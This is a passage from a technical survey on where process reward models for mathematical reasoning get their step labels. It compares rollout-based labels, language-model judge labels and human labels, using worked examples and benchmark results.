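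The likely reason is that a stricter rule rejects sound steps along with wrong steps that lead to a correct answer by luck. The table below gives the expected number of wrong labels in an invented batch of 100 steps, 80 sound and 20 wrong.

| Problems | p after a sound step | p after a wrong step | Wrong labels if one success is enough | Wrong labels if six are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.05 | 11 | 79 |
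| Easy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 6 |

On the hard problems, the strict rule rejects nearly every sound step because the completer seldom reaches six successes from any step. On the easy problems, it works better than the lenient rule because the completer often recovers from mistakes, so no single cut-off suits both sets. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that, in their data, failures after sound steps were a bigger problem than recoveries after mistakes. A different mix of problems or a different completer might favour a higher cut-off.

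Zhang and colleagues' data preparation may also have favoured the lenient rule. In their basic set-up, they deleted every step after the first one labelled 0. If all the rollouts from step 3 of a sound ten-step solution happened to fail, the data trained the PRM to treat that step as wrong and omitted the seven sound steps after it.

### Hard labels against soft labels

Soft labels avoid the choice of a cut-off and preserve the difference between one success and eight. Surprisingly, this helped little in early trials by Zhang and colleagues. Mean F1 on ProcessBench was 40.2% with either kind of label, and best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones. The difference was also insignificant on the 3 million examples. The researchers then kept only the 1.5 million on which a judge model and the rollouts agreed about where the first error was, and hard labels clearly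 did better on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues think that noise had hidden the difference between hard and soft labels. Suppose one rollout in eight succeeds after a wrong step. The hard label is 1, which is completely wrong, while the soft label of 0.125 is nearly right. Now suppose three in eight succeed after a sound step. The hard label of 1 is right, but the soft label of 0.375 makes the step look doubtful. Unfiltered data contains both cases, so the two labels' advantages can roughly cancel out.

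Filtering mainly removes examples whose hard labels are wrong. If the judge finds an error in a step from which a rollout succeeded, the judge and the hard label disagree, and the example is removed. In the remaining examples, the hard label usually matches the correctness of the step. The sound step with three successes stays because both methods accept it, but its soft label is still 0.375, so soft labels still mix the difficulty of the problem with the soundness of the step. The choice of loss may also account for part of the gap, since Zhang and colleagues describe training with cross-entropy on hard labels and squared error on soft ones.

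Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found no substantial difference between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels. Luo and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels. They had filtered their questions by difficulty but had not used a judge to remove lucky successes, so soft labels would have kept their advantage on wrong steps. They also do not explain how they labelled the small test set behind these figures. If those labels came from rollouts too, the 70.1% would show that soft labels help a PRM predict the completer's success, but it would be weak evidence that the PRM recognises a sound step.

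## Why a step that leads to success need not be correct

Suppose researchers knew V, a completer's chance of reaching the right answer, exactly for every prefix. Sampling error would play no part, but they still would not know which steps were correct. The argument goes as follows:

1. Whether a step is correct depends only on the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
2. V depends on the prefix and also on the completer that continues from it.
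3. Two completers can therefore give the same step different labels, although nothing about the step has changed.
4. As the number of rollouts grows, a soft label approaches V, and a hard label approaches 1 wherever V is above zero. Neither limit is step correctness, so no number of rollouts turns one quantity into the other.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels whole prefixes, as Uesato and colleagues did, so an error in one prefix counts against every longer one. But V can fall after a mistake and rise again once a later step corrects it, so soft labels of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 for three consecutive steps may all be accurate estimates of V.

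The argument assumes that a PRM should judge whether a step is correct. The other definition in use, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also notes, is that a PRM estimates eventual success. Under that definition, the only error in a soft label is sampling error, and it makes no sense to speak of false positives and false negatives.

The argument also does not show how much the difference matters in practice, since two quantities with different definitions could still agree on almost every step. Rollout labels would work as correctness labels if V were above some cut-off for every correct step and below it for every wrong one.

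### Four steps and two completers

The table below sorts four invented steps by whether each step is correct and whether a weak completer usually reaches the right answer from it.

| | Weak completer usually succeeds | Weak completer usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Problem: the price of a $40 shirt after a 25% discount. Step: "25% of 40 is 10." | Problem: the number of ways to tile a 3 × 12 board with dominoes. Step: "Let f(n) be the number of tilings of a 3 × n board. Then f(2) = 3." |
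| Wrong step | Problem: the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. Step: "The first four numbers add up to 11." | Problem: the sum of the primes below 20. Step: "The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 and 19." |

The shirt problem needs only one more subtraction. The tiling step is just as correct, but a weak completer seldom reaches the answer from there because it still has to find the recurrence f(n) = 4f(n − 2) − f(n − 4) and apply it five times to get f(12) = 2131.

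The first four whole numbers add up to 10, not 11, so a completer that kept adding to the running total of 11 would end at 211. But even a weak completer will often ignore that total, use the well-known shortcut 20 × 21 / 2 and get the right answer, 210. The primes problem has no such shortcut, so a weak completer adds up the list as it stands, including the 9, and gets 86. A strong one is more likely to notice that 9 is 3 × 3, remove it and get 77.

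Here are some plausible results for eight rollouts from each step:

| Step | Correct? | Weak completer: successes | Weak completer: hard label | Strong completer: successes | Strong completer: hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | yes | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Tiling | yes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Sum to 20 | no | 6 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Primes | no | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The weak completer produces a false negative on the tiling step and a false positive on the sum. The strong completer labels the tiling step correctly but produces false positives on the sum and the primes. Each completer gets two of the four labels wrong, and the strong completer gives all four steps the same label.

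More rollouts would not fix the weak completer's labels. Suppose its true chance of success is 0.005 from the tiling step, which is sound, and 0.02 from the primes step, which is wrong. With enough rollouts, the soft labels approach these values, so the wrong step scores four times as high as the sound one. Any cut-off low enough to accept the tiling step also accepts the primes step and the sum.

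*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a completer repairing a mistake. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution correctly writes 133 as (x + y)(x − y), but then states that 133 = 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this, solves for x and y, and gets fractions. A strong completer works out that x and y would not be whole numbers, tries other factors and finds 19 × 7, which gives 13² + 6² = 205. Its success reflects its mathematical ability and is little evidence that the step was sound.

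A wrong step can also lead to the right answer without being corrected. The tank solution cancels the two 6s, which is invalid but happens to give the correct value, 1/4. The completer then only has to copy out 1/4, so even a very weak completer succeeds after an error like this.

### Where rollout labels place the first error

Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels from four completers with the expert labels on ProcessBench and found both false negatives and false positives. When the rollouts place the first error too early, some sound step must have received a false negative. This happened mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved from scratch, as in the tiling example. When the rollouts place the first error too late, the step that the experts marked must have received a false positive. For the stronger Qwen model, this happened mostly on problems that it usually solved.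 Ding and colleagues suggest that the completer can repair the first error but eventually fails as more errors accumulate.

Among problems that a completer solved at least three quarters of the time, labels that misplaced the error tended to put it too late, though usually not by much. A PRM trained on these labels would learn roughly where solutions go wrong. But it would also learn to give a high score to the actual mistake and a low score to a step shortly after it, so its scores would be a poor guide to what a policy should change.

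Ding and colleagues report a noise ratio of 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. These figures appear to be the share of solutions in which the rollouts put the first error in the wrong place, so they don't mean that half of all step labels are wrong. If each label independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, about 52% of seven-step solutions (1 − 0.9⁷) would contain at least one wrong label.

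Rollouts are especially likely to miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed process. Once a solution has stated its final answer, the completer has nothing left to solve, so the last label normally just records whether that answer matches the answer key. If the answer is wrong, the last step gets a 0, so the labels show an error, though perhaps later than it occurred. If the answer is right, every step can get a 1, as would probably happen with the tank solution. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts can't deal with this kind of noise. They did find, however, that among solutions whose steps were all labeled correct, a smaller share contained hidden errors on problems that the completer usually solved. This fits ProcessBench, where experts found far fewer flawed processes behind right answers on grade-school problems than on Olympiad ones.

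Both kinds of error depend on how hard the completer finds the problem, so the same soft label can mean that a step is probably sound on one problem and almost certainly wrong on another. Suppose 80% of the steps in a batch are sound, and one step has exactly one success in eight rollouts. On a hard problem, the completer might succeed with probability 0.3 after a sound step and 0.05 after a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the step then has about a 74% chance of being sound. On an easy problem, where the two probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.5, that chance is below one in 10,000.

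This may explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems with images, argues that steps labelled correct on the basis of only a few successes behave like mislabelled wrong steps. It attributes many of those successes to later self-correction. But Zhang and colleagues got worse PRMs when they stopped counting such steps as correct. Both results make sense if, in the image data, these successes came mostly from repaired mistakes, while in the mathematics data they came mostly from sound steps on hard problems. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

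### How often hard labels match people's labels

*Math-Shepherd* compared automatic labels with the researchers' own labels on 160 steps. With four rollouts per step, hard labels from LLaMA2-13B matched the researchers' on 85% of steps, compared with 86% for the larger LLaMA2-70B. Methods that compare each step with a reference solution did clearly worse. A rule that looks for matching numbers reached 75.0%, and two language models that test whether one statement follows from another reached 61.3% and 75.6%.

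Xie and colleagues found much weaker agreement with the human labels on a test subset of PRM800K. The table gives their results for each of the seven Qwen2.5 completers.

| Qwen2.5 completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B, base | 65.5% | 69.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Mathematics, 7B, base | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Mathematics, 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 67.1% |
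| General, 7B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| General, 14B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 55.1% |
| General, 32B, instruction-tuned | 63.1% | 54.9% |

F1 here is presumably the standard harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class of steps, which differs from the ProcessBench version. If the class is wrong steps, precision is the share of steps labelled wrong that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that are labelled wrong.

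Specialisation in mathematics mattered more than size. Xie and colleagues also report that increasing the number of rollouts did not remove the mismatch with human labels, as one would expect if the mismatch comes mainly from what the rollout-based labels measure.

If F1 has its standard meaning, the figures in the table are consistent only if correct and wrong steps each made up about 40% to 60% of the test subset. Giving every step the more common label would then match the human labels on about 50% to 60% of steps, so the weakest completers' accuracy of 61% would be barely an improvement.

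The PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on uncorrected rollout labels scored some wrong steps too high and some correct steps too low. One solution needs the prime factors of 10101 and treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The PRM gave this step 88.9 out of 100, almost as much as the correct steps before it. False positive labels are likely for a step like this, because a completer that factorises 481 can still find the right answer. In another solution, the PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 from base 3 to 23. Xie and colleagues call this a typical false negative, but the example is not entirely clean, because the printed line has a 1 where the calculation needs a 2.

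Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained PRM passed 91.2% of sound solutions on GSM8K, 71.9% on MATH and 41.3% on OlympiadBench. One would expect this decline if false negatives became more common on hard problems, though some of it may come from the PRM being worse at judging harder mathematics.

Problem difficulty is the most obvious of several differences that help to explain why *Math-Shepherd* reports much better agreement than Xie and colleagues. *Math-Shepherd*'s 160 steps came from GSM8K, whereas PRM800K uses competition problems from MATH. A completer that can nearly always finish a grade-school problem produces few false negatives. False positives are probably rarer too, because a wrong number in a short chain of arithmetic usually carries through to the final answer.

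The completers also had an advantage because *Math-Shepherd* had already trained them on the questions. This doesn't invalidate the test, since the paper's own training data also consisted of labelled solutions to training questions. But about 270,000 of those roughly 440,000 solutions were for MATH problems, which the test did not cover. *Math-Shepherd* also labelled the data with LLemma-7B, which is smaller than the completers that produced the 85% and 86% figures.

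The gap of around 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is many times the sampling error. But difficulty and familiarity can't fully explain it, because *Athena* contains a third comparison that used PRM800K and found far better agreement than Xie and colleagues did. On 50 randomly chosen problems, with eight rollouts per step, hard labels were 78.2% accurate with Mistral-7B as the completer, 80.1% with Qwen2-7B, 83.4% with Qwen2.5-72B and 84.7% with Llama-3-70B.

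The mix of steps probably accounts for much of this difference. *Athena* reports that PRM800K labellers marked 76% of steps as good, 12% as neutral and 12% as bad. If neutral steps count as correct, a program that called every step correct would match the labellers 88% of the time. If the 50 problems had a similar mix, all four completers did worse than this program. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether rollout labels can find mistakes, and comparing it between studies is of little use unless their test sets contain similar shares of wrong steps.

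The *Athena* results also differ from those of Xie and colleagues in that larger completers did better. The mix of steps can explain this too, because a stronger completer mislabels fewer sound steps but more wrong ones.

### Would a perfect completer close the gap?

Rollout labels are noisy partly because, as Ding and colleagues write, "the completer model is not perfect and can make mistakes". Better language models would reduce the resulting false negatives, but they wouldn't eliminate false positives. A perfect completer would finish the tiling problem every time, so a failure would always mean that something in the prefix was wrong. But it would also notice that 9 isn't prime, correct the list and get 77, so the wrong step would still be labeled correct.

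Let s be the completer's chance of success after a sound step and r its chance after a wrong one. With K rollouts, a sound step gets a false negative with probability (1 − s)^K, and a wrong step gets a false positive with probability 1 − (1 − r)^K. A stronger completer normally has a higher s, which makes false negatives rarer, and a higher r, which makes false positives more common. The table shows the effect for three invented completers with K = 8. Its last two columns give the expected number of wrong labels among 100 steps, for two mixes of sound and wrong steps.

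| Completer | s | r | False negative rate | False positive rate | Wrong labels, 80 sound and 20 wrong | Wrong labels, 50 sound and 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.15 | 0.01 | 27% | 8% | 23 | 17 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.4% | 34% | 7 | 17 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.40 | <0.1% | 98% | 20 | 49 |

The strong completer makes slightly fewer errors than the weak one when 80% of the steps are sound, but nearly three times as many when half are wrong. This could explain why *Athena* found that larger completers help, while Xie and colleagues, whose test subset was probably close to balanced, found no steady benefit. In the 80/20 mix, the medium completer is best by a wide margin. In discussing their results, Ding and colleagues similarly argue that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem, because a very capable model may recover from any mistake in an easy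 problem, while a weak model may fail on a hard problem from any starting point.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) runs into the same difficulty, even though its step rewards are meant to measure progress towards the answer, not correctness. It scores a step by how much the step changes a completer's chance of success. If the completer can succeed from anywhere, that change is close to zero for good and bad steps alike. The paper varies the completer's strength by letting it sample K solutions and keep the best one. With a perfect checker, the completer's chance of success is 1 − (1 − V)^K, where V is its chance of success with a single sample. This is also the probability that a hard label based on K rollouts equals 1. Adding rollouts to a hard label is therefore equivalent to using a stronger completer, and both push the labels towards 1 on every step where success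 is possible. In one of the paper's search experiments, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32. That experiment measured final answers, so it supports the point about completer strength but doesn't show which K gives the best correctness labels.

The most direct evidence against the objection comes from a small experiment in *Athena*. It replaced the strong completer with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long reasoning in which it checks and revises its own work. More than 98% of the steps were then labelled "correct", compared with 81% in the team's larger rollout-labelled dataset, which used ordinary completers. The two sets of solutions may have differed, and the team describes the experiment as preliminary, but the likely reason for the increase is that the model repaired most of the mistakes it was given. It had only 7 billion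 parameters, compared with 72 billion for the completer it replaced, so the increase probably came from its habit of revising earlier steps. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues more generally that self-correction in reflective reasoning makes rollout labels noisier, because wrong steps look correct once the model has fixed them.

A defender of rollouts could instead ask for a perfect completer that accepts every line of the prefix as true and reasons without mistakes from there. Given the faulty list of primes, it would always answer 86, so the step would correctly receive a 0. Xie and colleagues move toward this by using a language model to discount rollouts that succeed only by revising the step.

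But such a completer is hard to define, because the claim that 133 = 13 × 10 contradicts ordinary arithmetic, and valid reasoning from contradictory statements can lead to any answer. It would also miss some mistakes. It could still accept the wrong running total without using it, and apply the formula for the sum to 20 instead. It would label step 2 of the tank solution as correct, because 16/64 does equal 1/4 and accepting the line doesn't lead to a wrong answer. At best, its labels would record whether a mistake changes the final answer, and not every mistake does.

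## Labels from a language-model judge

A language-model judge labels a step by reading it, rather than by checking which answers its continuations reach. It can therefore give step 2 of the tank problem a 0 because cancelling digits is invalid, even though almost any continuation ends in 1/4. Judge labels, like human labels, are meant to show whether the step is correct, but their quality depends on how well the judge can check the mathematics.

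### The judging procedure

Zhang and colleagues published the prompt they used to judge their 860,000 solutions. It contains the problem and the solution, with numbered tags around each paragraph, but no reference solution or correct answer. The judge analyses the paragraphs in order, recalculating where necessary. When it finds an error, it explains the cause, suggests a correction and stops, since later paragraphs may depend on the mistake. It ends its response with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect".

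The point where the analysis stops marks the first error, though this output doesn't name a step. If the judge analyses two steps of the tank solution and concludes "Incorrect", step 1 gets a 1, step 2 gets a 0 and step 3 gets no label. Most of PRM800K follows the same pattern.

Zheng and colleagues instead ask the judge for the index of the first error in each ProcessBench solution. One problem is to find the n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and returned the correct index.

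Asking a judge for a verdict on every step can work better than asking only for the index of the first wrong step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, compared the two on solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. With separate verdicts, GPT-5's F1 for finding the first error rose from 69.7% to 75.7%, but the weaker Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2% to 33.6%. They suggest that separate verdicts make a judge inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the judge is capable enough.

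Prompts also differ in how much information they give the judge. Zhang and colleagues' prompt provides the whole solution, including the final answer, before the judge analyses the first paragraph. *PRO-Step* adds the correct answer. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides only the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question. Step correctness doesn't depend on later text, so its prompt fits the definition best. A judge given the whole solution may label the same step differently depending on how the solution ends.

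### What the label measures

A judge can give different verdicts when it reads the same step twice. Its label depends on

J(step) = P(judge calls the step correct | text shown, judge, prompt)

A single verdict is one draw from this distribution, and a majority vote over many draws gives 1 if J is above one half and 0 if it is below. As with rollouts, repetition removes sampling noise, but the label still doesn't measure correctness. Better models improve judge labels more than rollout labels. A perfect judge would have J = 1 for every correct step and J = 0 for every wrong one, whereas a perfect completer would still succeed after many wrong steps.

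Majority voting helps only where the judge is right more often than not. If the judge misses a particular mistake 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes misses it 73% of the time. In practice, the gains have been small. Eight votes raised Xiong and colleagues' ProcessBench scores by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. Pandit and colleagues found that up to 16 votes from gpt-oss-20B, set to think briefly, hardly improved its step verdicts. Letting the same model think longer raised its F1 on that task from 59.7% to 70.9%.

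A stricter voting rule can catch more errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a proof only if all eight passes of its verifier accept it. If each pass independently missed a mistake 60% of the time, all eight would miss it only 1.7% of the time. However, if each pass had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, the chance of at least one rejection over eight passes would be 34%. Both figures assume independent passes, but passes by the same model aren't independent, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will tend to miss the same mistake every time.

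A judge's accuracy depends partly on how well it can solve problems itself. Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted models as judges, and the models' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve very hard problems. The weakest judges accepted almost every step. But a model that solves problems well can still judge poorly. In tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best model at writing undergraduate-level proofs, yet it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs it judged.

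When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was higher on most problems than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues see this as grounds for optimism, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps the model wrote correctly, so the two shares are equal. To do better, a judge only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

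### How judges go wrong

The judges' most common failure in these tests is missing a subtle mistake. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. This is invalid because different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and x are at x = 1. The human annotators caught the error, but Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the error. In another example, the same judge accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

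Some of this leniency may reflect a difference in standards. The annotators marked a step wrong if it lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. A judge that checks only whether a claim is plausible will accept many steps that the annotators rejected.

Judges also reject valid steps, particularly when the argument is unfamiliar. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that failed to verify three valid proofs because its underlying model lacked knowledge of a specialised field's conventions. In commutative algebra, for example, "ring" usually means a ring in which ab = ba. A step that replaces ab with ba without comment is then valid, but a judge without that knowledge may label it an unjustified assumption.

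Something other than the step itself may also influence a judge's label. If the judge works out that the tank solution's final answer of 1/4 is correct and reasons backwards from it, it may accept the cancelled digits as a shortcut. Including the correct answer in the judge's input could make this more likely, although it would also help the judge detect mistakes in solutions with wrong final answers. It is unclear how often judges make this kind of error.

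Better evidence that presentation matters comes from the same study of research-level proofs, which used a set of cases where false claims appeared in rigorous-looking proofs. Ordinary judges that read a whole proof at once missed such errors, but the step-by-step checker, which traced the outside results that each step relied on, rejected all the invalid proofs. Because the researchers selected these cases to be difficult, the results show that a polished format can hide an error but not how often it does.

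### Errors that the judge and policy share

Two judges with the same overall accuracy can produce data of very different quality. Suppose that nine tenths of a policy's mistakes are unrelated slips, and a judge has a 20% chance of missing each one. The other tenth come from a misconception the judge shares, such as treating 9 as prime, so it misses all of them. The judge still catches 72% of all the mistakes.

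The judge correctly rejects most of the slips, so their average label is 0.2, and a PRM that learns this average still gives them low scores. For the misconception, the average label is close to 1, so the PRM learns to give it a high score. More data or more votes from the same judge won't help. The policy also makes this mistake repeatedly, so the PRM fails to catch an error that the policy needs to have corrected.

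Judges and policies often have similar training, so they are likely to share errors. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2-Math-Instruct wrote the solutions and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a later model from the same developer, judged them. Direct evidence of shared errors is limited. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those mistakes may have been harder to spot.

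In the same experiment, the difference was clearer on correct steps. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% in GPT-5's. This fits the idea that a judge more readily accepts reasoning like its own, but it doesn't show that the judge misses its own errors.

### How well judges find the first error

The table shows three early judges on the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench. On flawed solutions, a judge had to name exactly the right step. The final column gives the mean F1 over all four problem sets.

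| Judge | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, sound | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, sound | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% | 96.9% | 36.6% | 90.9% | 61.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge Zhang and colleagues used to label steps, located the error in little more than a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, even with eight votes. QwQ-32B-Preview found more errors but also reported errors in 32% of the correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, was much better both at finding errors and at recognizing correct solutions.

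These results date from 2024, and researchers have since built harder tests. PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in 2025, requires a verdict on every step. As Pandit and colleagues explain, a language model introduced its errors by altering correct solutions, so they may differ from the mistakes models make naturally. *Hard2Verify* uses 200 unaltered solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Annotators, most with graduate training in mathematics, judged all 1,860 steps.

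When asked to name the first error, GPT-5 reached an F1 of 69.7%, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model, reached 60.6%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell to 16.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0% on ProcessBench to 2.5%. The drop comes partly from harder problems, but the older models also had to check proofs written by much stronger models and apply a higher standard of justification.

By May 2026, the best systems were doing better on this test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested a method that rewrites a proof as separate modules, checks each one and maps the results back to the original steps. Both the method and its baseline found around 90% of the errors in *Hard2Verify*. That figure is recall, so it doesn't count sound steps that a judge rejects. On ArxivMathGradingBench, a longer and harder test, the new method found considerably more errors than the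 baseline.

Kong and colleagues tested more recent judges on 888 university-level proofs. In the table's final column, a rejection counts only to the extent that the judge's explanation matched the experts' account of the error.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, with explanation scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
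| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and many of their correct rejections came with an incorrect or incomplete explanation. A judge that rejects a proof for the wrong reason will probably put the 0 on the wrong step. The rates would likely be better on ordinary proofs, since Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts tended to disagree.

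Their experts also read past the first error, because a proof often contains a harmless slip before the mistake that invalidates it. They separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a notation error. A judge that stops at the first error may label only the slip and miss the serious mistake. The researchers note that stronger models sometimes reject a proof over minor issues, which may explain part of GPT-5.5's 21% rejection rate on valid proofs.

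### Auditing judge labels

Benchmarks measure judges on selected solutions, so researchers also need to check the labels they train on. *PRO-Step* used QwQ-32B to label the searches, reasoning and answers of a model that looks up documents. The research team labelled 50 of the model's trajectories by the same criteria and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps.

QwQ-32B marked 64% of steps in the training data as good. If the researchers marked about the same share as good in their sample, they would agree with it 54% of the time by chance, since 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54. The 84% agreement would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.65. At an average of 3.5 steps per trajectory, the audit covers only about 175 steps, so the estimate is fairly rough.

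The kappa of 0.12 for reasoning steps comes from the separate audit in which Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps. Overall, it agreed with QwQ-32B 80.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. It was slightly stricter, marking 255 steps as good, compared with 274 for QwQ-32B. The two models agreed on 91% of answer steps and 77% of search steps, but only 56% of reasoning steps.

Pure reasoning steps make up only 0.5% of the training labels, so disagreement about them has little direct effect on the PRM. The 84% agreement is an unreliable guide to a judge's labels in mathematics. Under the *PRO-Step* rubric, a step is bad by default and gets a 0 if it adds no information, even if it is true. Agreement therefore concerns progress and support from the documents as well as correctness. QwQ-32B also saw the right answer, which makes answer steps easier to label.

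### PRMs that write a critique before scoring

An ordinary PRM gives its score immediately after reading a step. Some newer PRMs first write a critique, as a judge does, and then give a verdict. *PRO-Step* trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way on QwQ-32B's explanations and labels. For a step with explanation v and verdict r, the loss is

L = −[ log P(v | prefix) + log P(r | prefix, v) ]

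The first term trains the PRM to write the explanation, and the second trains it to give the verdict that follows. If QwQ-32B rejected a valid step for a bad reason, the PRM learns to reproduce both the verdict and the reason.

GenPRM, by Zhao and colleagues, and ThinkPRM, by Khalifa and colleagues, are PRMs from 2025 that write critiques. According to Xiong and colleagues, both rely on rejection sampling, in which researchers generate many critiques, keep the acceptable ones and fine-tune the model on them. Xiong and colleagues instead trained their model, StepWiser, with reinforcement learning. StepWiser writes a critique and a verdict on a step, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

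They compared these training methods on ProcessBench, using the same labels for each. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an ordinary classifier reached a mean F1 of 24.1%, critiques with rejection sampling reached 23.1%, and critiques with reinforcement learning reached 36.2%. With 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning reached 60.5% with critiques and 47.9% without them. Critiques therefore helped the larger model a great deal, but the smaller model did not benefit from them without reinforcement learning.

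StepWiser's training labels come from rollouts, although it is prompted to judge whether a step contains "any explicit errors". In the simplest version, a step gets a positive label if at least one of 16 rollouts succeeds. The model maximizes its expected reward by accepting a step whenever similar steps usually get a positive label, which happens once the completer's chance of success exceeds about 4%. Xiong and colleagues also balanced the positive and negative examples, which raises this threshold somewhat but doesn't make it a test of correctness.

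Step 2 of the tank solution would get a positive label. A critique that correctly objected to cancelling digits and ended in "Negative" would receive no reward, while one that overlooked the error would receive a reward of 1. Training on many such cases would teach the model to accept mistakes that don't affect the answer, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

Xiong and colleagues also tried labels based on how a step changes the success rate. One version divides the rate after the step by the rate before it and labels the step negative if the ratio is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, a mistake that reduces the rate from 60% to 30% is labelled negative, even though many rollouts still recover. At 7 billion parameters, a model trained on these labels scored 60.5% on ProcessBench and one trained on a related version scored 61.9%, compared with 53.8% for the simplest labels.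 But the cancelled digits would still be labelled positive, because the success rate is nearly 100% both before and after them, and a sound step could be labelled negative if it commits the solution to a difficult method.

StepWiser probably scores well on expert labels because the critique lets the model use mathematical knowledge it already had, and because most real mistakes reduce the chance of success. About three quarters of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench end in a wrong answer, so the benchmark contains relatively few cases in which the success target and step correctness clearly conflict.

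## The three label sources compared

The most direct way to compare label sources is to train the same model on each and test the results, as Zhang and colleagues did in January 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Two of their PRMs learned from the same 860,000 solutions by Qwen2-Math-Instruct. One used hard labels from rollouts, with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct as the completer, and the other used labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A third PRM learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and a fourth from the published *Math-Shepherd* labels, which also come from rollouts but cover different solutions.

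The team counted about 264,000 human-labelled examples after removing overlap with the test set. PRM800K has only about 100,000 solutions, so these examples are probably not whole solutions. It is therefore hard to tell how much smaller the human-labelled dataset was.

### Two tests, two rankings

The team tested each PRM on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection. For best-of-8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, and the team selected the solution with the highest product of PRM step scores.

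| Training labels | Examples | ProcessBench, mean F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 28.9% | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) | 860,000 | 40.1% | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5% | 65.3% |
| Human | 264,000 | 56.5% | 64.9% |

On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels did best, followed by the ones trained on the judge's labels and the team's rollout labels. The order was reversed in best-of-8, and a majority vote, which needs no reward model, beat all three with 66.2%. At least one of the eight solutions was right on 74.7% of problems, so a better PRM could have beaten the vote.

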